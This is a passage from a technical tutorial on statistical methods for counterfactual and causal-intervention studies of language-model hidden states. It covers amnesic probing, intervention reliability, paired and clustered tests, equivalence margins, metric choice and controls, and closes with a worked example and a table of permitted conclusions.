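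They removed each feature with the procedure from *Amnesic Probing*, which trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than always guessing the most common class. In one RoBERTa model, this cut a probe's accuracy on the context feature from 88% to 41%, but the model's accuracy on the inference task changed from 79.8% by only 0.09 points. Removing both features raised task accuracy by 0.32 points. Even removing the correct answer lowered this model's task accuracy by only 1.57 points, although it lowered another RoBERTa model's by 16.53.

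Removing a few random directions had no effect on the task either. By the usual reasoning, the two features would be irrelevant to the task, even though its answers depend only on them. Rozanova and colleagues reject this conclusion and suggest that the procedure removes too little of a highly redundant representation.

The random baseline stays near zero because removing $r$ random directions from a vector with $d$ dimensions removes, on average, only a fraction $r/d$ of its squared length. With 10 directions out of 1,024, that is about 1%. An intervention that exceeded this baseline would not prove much, because deleting any few directions along which the hidden states vary a lot might exceed it too. A stronger control would remove directions with the same total variance as the tested ones, or directions that a probe has found for an irrelevant property, such as whether the glass is clean.

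Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse, deleting everything except the directions found by the probe. As they added directions back, accuracy rose much faster with the probe's directions than with random ones for the relation between the phrases, both features together, and the correct answer. For the context feature, the advantage was too small to support a conclusion. As few as three random directions sometimes restored the original accuracy and sometimes gave much less, so a study needs many random draws.

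### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention may fail to change the target property fully, or it may change other properties too. *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) calls avoiding the first problem completeness and avoiding the second selectivity. This selectivity is a property of an intervention and is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which is the difference between two accuracies.

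They measured both with separate probes, trained on other data, that estimate which value of a property a hidden state encodes. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, let $p$ be the probability that this probe gives to the new value after the intervention. The formulas for completeness then simplify to

$$c_{\text{change}} = p \qquad\qquad c_{\text{remove}} = 1 - 2\,\lvert p - 0.5 \rvert$$

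Changing the value succeeds fully when $p$ is 1, and removing it succeeds fully when $p$ is 0.5. Selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of the shift in the probe's probabilities for a different property to the largest possible shift. The overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of the degree of success and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the girl with the keys locks the door". The target property was the number of the subject ("girl"), and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). Each method has a setting that controls its strength, and past a certain point a stronger intervention lost selectivity. These are the scores for four of the six methods at their most reliable settings:

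| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlterRep | Changes the value along linear directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the value using the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the value along linear directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the value along linear directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

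AlterRep is the method from the relative-clause study, and INLP is the removal procedure Rozanova and colleagues used. Both used the same classifiers here, but INLP's completeness of 0.33 means the separate probe still gave one of the values a probability of about 83% on average. Incomplete removal could therefore also help explain why removing features had so little effect on the inference task.

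Canby and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the low removal scores. Every English noun in such a sentence is singular or plural, so the separate probe's training data included no hidden states without number, and its output for such a state may be unreliable. The experiment also covers only one small model, its final layer and one non-target property. A study of fullness could run the same check with separate probes for cleanliness and for the type of container.

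### Hidden states that no sentence produces

An intervention can also create a hidden state that the model would never compute from real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a two-dimensional example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states lie within a distance $r$ of the origin, and two of them are at $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin and therefore outside the natural range. The paper proves a similar result for nearly all shapes of the natural region.

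They then measured the distance between natural and altered states for three common methods: shifting states along an average difference, rebuilding them with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping learned subspaces between runs. For all three, this distance exceeded the baseline, which was the distance between the natural distribution and itself.

These methods can still be valid when they produce unnatural states. If the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, any added vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ leaves the result unchanged, so it is usually harmless. A state is dangerous when it activates a pathway the model doesn't use on real text. The output can then change as the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works. Grant and colleagues reduced this problem in a model with 7 billion parameters by penalizing unnatural states when they trained the intervention,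 and the intervention's accuracy stayed the same.

Researchers can run a similar check in a patching study by measuring how far each altered state is from its nearest natural states, then comparing that with the same distance for natural states. Copying a whole hidden state, as in the patches for the glass sentence, keeps that vector natural, but its combination with the rest of the run may still be unnatural. For example, the state at one word may be computed from "empty" while the states for earlier words still encode "full".

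### Swapping the word instead of the vector

Some interventions have a direct equivalent in text, which allows a further control. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can detect changes to its own hidden states. They showed the model ten words and either left its hidden states alone or added a concept vector at one of the words. To make this vector, they took the hidden state for a request such as "Tell me about bread.", subtracted the average for many other words, and rescaled the result. The model had to give the position of the change or answer "none". Qwen3-4B found the right position in 54% of cases, LLaMA-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

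To test whether the concept vector only makes one word look out of place, Zou and colleagues replaced that word with the concept word or a random word, without editing the hidden states. The models picked the replaced position only 1% to 11% of the time, with no consistent advantage for the concept word, so an out-of-place word is not enough to explain the result.

But the concept vectors were three to six times as long as the hidden states they were added to, so they may have caused a much larger change than any new word does. A second control added vectors of the same length in random directions. Accuracy was 0.8% for Qwen, 6.7% for LLaMA and zero for Gemma, and the models reported a change no more often than with no intervention. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the result either.

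The comparison with random directions is still biased towards the concept vectors, because Zou and colleagues screened most of the models' English vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that each model located best, but didn't screen the random directions. They tested the chosen concepts on new lists of words, so the effect is real for those concepts, but the accuracy for a typical concept is probably lower. Screening a similar number of random directions in the same way would show whether some of them also work.

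## Testing the effect against its baselines and reading the result

After running the controls, the researcher has the distance from each original sentence to its counterfactual edit and to each control. The researcher can claim semantic sensitivity only if the distance to the edit exceeds the distances to the controls by more than chance would produce.

### Comparing each edit with its own controls

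The per-item difference applies the $\Delta_\ell$ used for lexical substitutions to each sentence $i$ and each control $c$:

$$\Delta_i^{c} = d(x_i, x_i^{\text{cf}}) - d(x_i, x_i^{c})$$

where $x_i$ is the original, $x_i^{\text{cf}}$ its counterfactual edit, $x_i^{c}$ the control sentence, and $d$ the distance at one layer. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero, using $t = \bar{\Delta} / (s/\sqrt{n})$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Yang and colleagues use this test for divergences between outputs, and it works the same way for distances.

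Pairing matters because some sentences produce large distances under any edit. Suppose the counterfactual and control distances each have a standard deviation of 0.08 across sentences and a correlation of 0.8. Their difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.05. An analysis that ignored the pairing would need five times as many sentences for the same precision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing for the same reason when two models answer the same questions. If a sentence has several substitutions, the analysis should average their distances first, so that each sentence contributes one difference.

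A flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so it requires a different method. Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap. They draw cases at random with replacement, keeping each case's edit and paraphrase together, and recompute the difference in flip rates. They repeat this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of repeats in which the difference is zero or negative. Their Python package, cfprompt, implements these tests.

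A study that requires the edit to exceed every control doesn't need to correct for the number of controls, because one failure is enough to rule out the claim. It does need to correct for the number of layers tested if it reports an effect when any layer shows one, as studies usually do.

### Correcting for layers and metrics

With 12 independent tests, one per layer, and no real effect, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042 here. Holm's procedure is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. For three tests with p-values of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.03, all three pass under Holm but only the first passes under Bonferroni.

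Both procedures are stricter than necessary for layers, because neighbouring layers usually give similar results. A max-statistic test takes this similarity into account:

1. Compute $t$ at every layer and record the largest value.
2. Reverse the signs of a random selection of items' differences, using the same selection at every layer.
3. Recompute $t$ at every layer and again record the largest.
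4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of these maxima at least as large as the real one, counting the unflipped data as one of them.

This assumes that without an effect, an item's difference is as likely to be positive as negative by the same amount.

Using several metrics multiplies the number of tests again. Twelve layers, two pooling methods and three distance measures make 72 tests. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends naming one or a few primary comparisons before seeing the data and applying Holm's procedure to those. The Python library *evalci* (2026) corrects for every comparison it runs, which makes it harder for researchers to correct only for the ones they choose to report.

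### Counting templates, not sentences

Because sentences from one template share its peculiarities, the ordinary standard error is usually too small. Miller gives a clustered version, which for paired differences is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c} (\Delta_i - \bar{\Delta})\Big)^2}$$

where $c$ now runs over templates. If the deviations within a template mostly have the same sign, their sum is large and the standard error grows. For equal-sized templates with $m$ sentences each and a correlation of $\rho$ between sentences from the same template, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

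*The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) has this problem, with 6,684 pairs of scenarios built from only 115 templates. It clusters the standard errors by template and adjusts them where there are few templates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. A mixed-effects model can instead estimate the variation between templates directly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that such a model may assume the same variation for every cluster even when some clusters are much more uniform than others.

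Results can be dependent because they share words as well as templates. If "full" and "empty" appear in all ten templates, any peculiarity of those two words can affect all ten results. A mixed-effects model can include both templates and word pairs, but no model can estimate the variation between word pairs from a single pair. Even prompts without explicit templates may be related. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found signs of clustering in every benchmark it examined.

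#### How much this can change

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows how a result can disappear after both corrections. The experiment tested whether Mistral-7B uses demographic identity when it predicts survey answers. At each of 32 layers in turn, Robbani copied the outputs of the attention heads from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the first group's real answers. The experiment covered six types of group, such as combinations of race and political ideology, with 12 pairs of groups per type and 20 questions per pair.

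Robbani first treated the 240 items as independent and found a significant layer for four of the six types, even after a max-statistic correction. Robbani then averaged the 20 questions within each pair and flipped the signs of the 12 averages, and none of the types remained significant. For race and ideology, the p-value rose from 0.0005 to 0.066.

That type did pass at layer 11 (p = 0.002). An earlier part of the study had picked out this layer before the search through all layers, so the test needed no correction for choosing it, though the result still had to remain significant after correction for 12 tests at layers fixed in advance. Holding out whole templates gives a probing study the same advantage.

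With $K$ templates, a sign-flip test also can't give a one-sided p-value below $1/2^K$. For five templates that minimum is 0.031, so no effect, however large, could pass a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers, which would take at least eight templates. A max-statistic test could still reach 0.031 with five, but only if the effect had the same sign in all of them.

### When the difference is not significant

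If "empty" doesn't move the hidden states significantly farther than "filled", the two edits may have the same effect, or the study may be too small to detect the difference. With nine independent sentences and a standard deviation of 0.05, a true difference of 0.02 would give a $t$ of only about 1.2 on average.

Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence that there is no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of those that concluded there was no effect did so from a non-significant result. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical test can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. Researchers can show that a difference is too small to matter, but they have to define "too small" first.

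An equivalence test does this with a margin $m$, which the researcher sets before seeing the data. The usual version runs two one-sided tests:

$$t_L = \frac{\bar{\Delta} + m}{\text{SE}} \qquad\qquad t_U = \frac{\bar{\Delta} - m}{\text{SE}}$$

If $t_L$ is significantly above zero and $t_U$ is significantly below zero, the true difference probably lies between $-m$ and $m$. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to requiring the 90% confidence interval to fall entirely within that range. A researcher who wants to show only that the counterfactual edit has no larger effect than the control needs just the $t_U$ test.

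A result can also be significantly different from zero but small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, set an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points for the difference between the two languages. Four models had significant differences, but none exceeded 4.8 points, so all four passed the equivalence test. If neither test succeeds, the result should be reported as undetermined.

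#### Setting the margin

The margin determines what "equivalent" means. Clinicians use a margin of 9 millimetres for back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, because patients who improve by that much say they feel slightly better. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, which was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters.

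There is no natural threshold for how large a difference in hidden-state distance must be to matter, but the controls can provide one. A researcher could build two independent sets of synonyms for a pilot sample and measure how much their average distances differ. If one set moves the hidden states 0.02 farther than the other, a difference of 0.02 between "empty" and "filled" need not reflect meaning. When no such standard exists, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study can reliably detect. This is practical, but it gives a small study a wide margin, which makes a finding of "equivalence" less informative.

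*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the narrowest equivalence margin that its data support instead of choosing one, so readers can decide whether it is narrow enough. A study needs to report at least a margin set in advance or the narrowest one its data support. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had stated a margin in advance.

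#### How many items an equivalence test needs

If the true difference is zero, the number of independent items needed for 80% power is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282)\, s}{m}\right)^2$$

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items required. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a margin of 0.02 requires 54 items and a margin of 0.01 requires about 215.

Singh uses a similar formula but replaces 1.282 with 0.842. In one comparison of two compressed models, one model was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of questions. Singh calculates that a margin of 2 percentage points would require 2,730 questions, while Lakens's formula gives about 3,780. Lakens's formula is correct when the true difference is zero, because the test can fail on either side. With 2,730 questions, the test would then have only about 60% power.

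### Choosing what to measure

When a study measures answers, the choice of metric can decide whether it finds an effect. The flip rate and mutual information use only the answers themselves. For yes-or-no questions, let $p_{ab}$ be the share of cases in which the model answers $a$ to the original prompt and $b$ to the edited one. The mutual information is

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} p_{ab} \log \frac{p_{ab}}{p_{a\cdot}\, p_{\cdot b}}$$

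where $p_{a\cdot}$ and $p_{\cdot b}$ are the overall shares of each answer. It is 0 if the two answers are unrelated, and higher values usually mean that the edit changed less.

Mutual information has two weaknesses. Its maximum depends on the balance of answers. If no answer ever changes, mutual information is 0.69 when half the answers are "yes" but only 0.056 when 99% are. It also can't distinguish perfect agreement from perfect reversal, because the first answer completely determines the second in both cases. The phi coefficient, the correlation between the two sets of answers, does distinguish them.

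The Jensen–Shannon and KL divergences also detect changes that don't flip an answer, but they don't show the direction of a change. A few items can dominate the average KL divergence.

#### The power simulation

Yang and colleagues simulated edits of known size to see which metrics would detect them. They began with the log-odds of "yes" that the two Llama models gave for the original MedPerturb cases. For a simulated paraphrase, they added random noise to each value. For a simulated targeted edit, they added noise of the same size plus an extra random shift. They varied the sizes of the noise and the shift and ran each combination 1,000 times.

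For the smaller model's answers on whether a patient needed a visit, the two divergences detected moderately large shifts almost every time. The flip rate, mutual information and phi detected them about 5% of the time, the rate expected from false positives alone. On the question where this model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, mutual information and phi never detected a shift. When there was no extra shift, the tests gave false positives 4.3% of the time on average, and no test's rate exceeded 7.5%.

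The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of the divergences over the flip rate. It calculated the divergences from exact probabilities but drew a single random answer per case for the other metrics, so part of the gap comes from sampling noise. In one of Miller's examples, using probabilities instead of sampling one answer per question cuts the variance by two thirds. The recommendation still holds for studies with access to the probabilities, since sampling would only add noise.

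The extra shifts were also equally likely to go in either direction, so the simulation does not cover effects that consistently favour one answer, which are usually the concern in a study of bias.

#### Signed regression and Bias-in-Bios

A signed regression measures such effects. Yang and colleagues used it in their biography task, for which they took equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses from a dataset called Bias-in-Bios. They recorded each Qwen3 model's log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" and fitted

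$$\Delta_i = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the log-odds after the swap minus the log-odds after a matched paraphrase, $d_i$ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error.

Swapping gender in both directions lets the regression remove effects that both swaps share. Suppose any swap raises the log-odds by 0.3 because the text reads less naturally, while the change in gender itself lowers them by 0.5 for swaps to female and raises them by 0.5 for swaps to male. Swaps to female then change the log-odds by −0.2 in total, and swaps to male by +0.8. With equal numbers of each, the shared 0.3 cancels and $\beta$ is −0.5.

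These are the results for the smaller model against matched paraphrases:

| Measure | Effect, 4,472 biographies | p | Effect, 1,724 other biographies | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip rate | +0.006 | < 0.001 | +0.003 | 0.093 |
| Mutual information | −0.045 | < 0.001 | −0.022 | 0.078 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | +0.004 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | +0.004 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| KL divergence | +0.022 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | +0.022 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
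| Regression coefficient | −0.52 | far below 10⁻²⁰ | −0.55 | far below 10⁻²⁰ |

A researcher who used only the flip rate would have reported no significant effect in the smaller set. The regression found nearly the same shift in both sets, with much stronger evidence.

A log-odds shift of half a unit would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to 38%. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so few biographies were close enough to 50% for the shift to change the answer. Gender swaps flipped only 0.6 percentage points more answers than paraphrases, or about 27 of the 4,472. The models respond to gendered words in the stereotypical direction, but this rarely changes their answers to such easy questions. The same shift could matter much more in a task with many borderline cases.

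Averages of signed effects can hide changes that cancel. Singh compared accuracy in 1,707 pairs of original and compressed models on various tasks. In 145 pairs the two accuracies were identical, yet in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. A study should therefore report both a signed and an unsigned measure.

The same reasoning applies to the model's internal representations. Projecting a difference vector onto a fullness direction gives a signed measure, unlike distance. The regression on these projections needs original sentences split evenly between full and empty containers, with a matched substitution for each sentence. Reversing the same pair of sentences adds no information, because it only changes the sign of the vector. A probe's accuracy has the same defect as the flip rate, so its log-odds are usually a better measure.

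### Running the analysis on known cases

A study may find no effect because its method doesn't work, so it needs a positive control, a case where the effect certainly exists. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in the 100 MedPerturb cases and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 96% for the larger one. These rates exceeded the paraphrase baseline by 84 and 96 percentage points, and the differences were significant on all five metrics. The larger model's answers reversed almost completely, so phi fell by 1.92 out of a possible 2, but mutual information fell by only 0.217.

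The negative control was the same question with the patient's age raised by one year. For the smaller model, four of the five metrics showed no significant difference between this change and paraphrasing, and the fifth, KL, was just under the 0.05 threshold at p = 0.046. With five metrics, two models and two baselines, about one such result would be expected by chance.

The positive control shows that the tests can detect a change that affects nearly every answer, but not that they could detect a subtle gender bias. A better set of positive controls would include effects close in size to those the study is designed to detect.

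A positive control can show that a test misses an effect that should be there. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) examined whether hidden states contain the result of an arithmetic step. One test compared how accurately probes could read the correct combination of two numbers, such as their sum, and the wrong one, such as their difference. Merin tried it at the token just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the result, where the result should be present, but the test didn't detect it. Probes could read even arbitrary functions of the two numbers there with 99% to 100% accuracy, so the correct combination couldn't score noticeably higher. A replacement test, based on how much of the variance each combination explained, passed on two new sets of problems.

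Merin counted a test as unscorable rather than null if its positive control failed. The study set separate thresholds in advance for "yes" and "no", with "unclear" between them. To set the threshold for "yes", Merin simulated 420 sets of hidden states that lacked the effect, took the largest score, multiplied it by 1.5, and rounded up.

In the glass study, the "drink" or "pour" sentence from the patching example could serve as a positive control. If the edit reverses the model's preference between the two words, the chosen measure should detect a difference in the final hidden state. For a negative control, the researcher can run the whole analysis with one synonym as the counterfactual edit and another as its control. Over many such pairs, about 5% of the tests should be significant at the 5% level. A much higher rate would mean the standard errors are too small or the synonyms are poorly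 matched.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher edits 100 sentences about containers and measures distances at 12 layers. At the layer with the largest effect, the standard deviation of every per-item difference is 0.05, so the standard error is $0.05/\sqrt{100} = 0.005$.

| Control | Mean distance | Counterfactual (0.10) minus control | t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
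| Identical pair | 0.00 | 0.10 | 20 |
| Lexical substitution (synonym) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Same-template non-counterfactual | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Random pair | 0.40 | −0.30 | −60 |

The edit moves the hidden states far more than numerical noise does, twice as far as a synonym does, and a quarter as far as an unrelated sentence does.

The comparison with the same-template control is less convincing. A $t$ of 2 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.024, which would be significant at the 0.05 level if the researcher had tested only this layer. But the researcher chose the layer from 12, so the difference is not significant at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0042, which requires a $t$ of about 2.7.

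Suppose the sentences come from ten templates with ten sentences each, and the differences within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.3}$, or 1.92, to about 0.0096. The $t$ for the synonym falls from 10 to 5.2, which still passes the correction with only ten templates. The $t$ for the same-template control falls from 2 to 1.04.

Suppose the researcher instead wanted to claim that the edit and the same-template control have equivalent effects, with a preset margin of 0.02. Without clustering by template, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.018, which is within the margin. With clustering, it runs from −0.008 to 0.028, which extends past the margin, so the claim fails. Ignoring the templates would overstate the evidence both that a difference exists and that it is small. If the true difference is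 zero, the researcher would need about 20 templates to have a good chance of showing equivalence.

These results permit the following claim: "At one of the 12 layers, changing whether a container was full moved the hidden states farther than replacing a word with a synonym did. We could not determine whether it moved them farther than other content changes in the same sentence frames." This is evidence of semantic sensitivity if the synonyms are valid and start about as far from the original words as the counterfactual words do. Even then, it is not evidence that the model responds to fullness in particular.

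### What each pattern of results permits

The patterns below apply when the positive control succeeded and the tests account for layers and templates. "Exceeds" means a significantly larger distance, unless the row refers to answers or projections.

| Result | Strongest conclusion | Next control to run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The edit doesn't exceed identical pairs | The study detected no response at these layers with this measure | Repeat in FP32 and at the edited word, then try a positive control with a smaller effect |
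| The edit exceeds identical pairs, and no other control has been run | The model responds to the changed text | Lexical substitutions at the same position |
| The edit is closer to the original than random pairs are | The two sentences are more alike than unrelated ones, which shared words could explain | Lexical substitutions at the same position |
| The edit doesn't exceed lexical substitutions, and the equivalence test fails | Undetermined | More templates and word pairs |
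| The edit is equivalent to lexical substitutions within the preset margin | Any extra distance due to meaning is smaller than the margin, though the model may still represent the property | Projection onto a direction estimated from other words |
| The edit exceeds lexical substitutions but not same-template non-counterfactuals | The model responds to more than a change of wording, but perhaps equally to any change of content | Same-template edits matched for position, word type and surprisal, with more templates |
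| The edit moves the hidden states less than a control does | The control causes a larger disturbance, which doesn't show that the model ignores the property | A check by readers that the control keeps the property, then a control matched for edit size |
| The edit exceeds all matched controls in one template | The model responds more strongly to this change than to the controls in that sentence frame | New templates, with whole ones held out |
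| The edit exceeds all matched controls in held-out templates | The larger response to this change generalises across the frames and words tested | Networks with randomised layers, then patching from each kind of control sentence |
| Distances don't differ, but projections onto a held-out direction do | The hidden states carry information about the property without moving unusually far | The same projection for every control, then patching along that direction |
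| Answers change more than sampling noise but not more than after paraphrases | The model responds to the new text, but perhaps only to its wording | A signed regression with edits in both directions |
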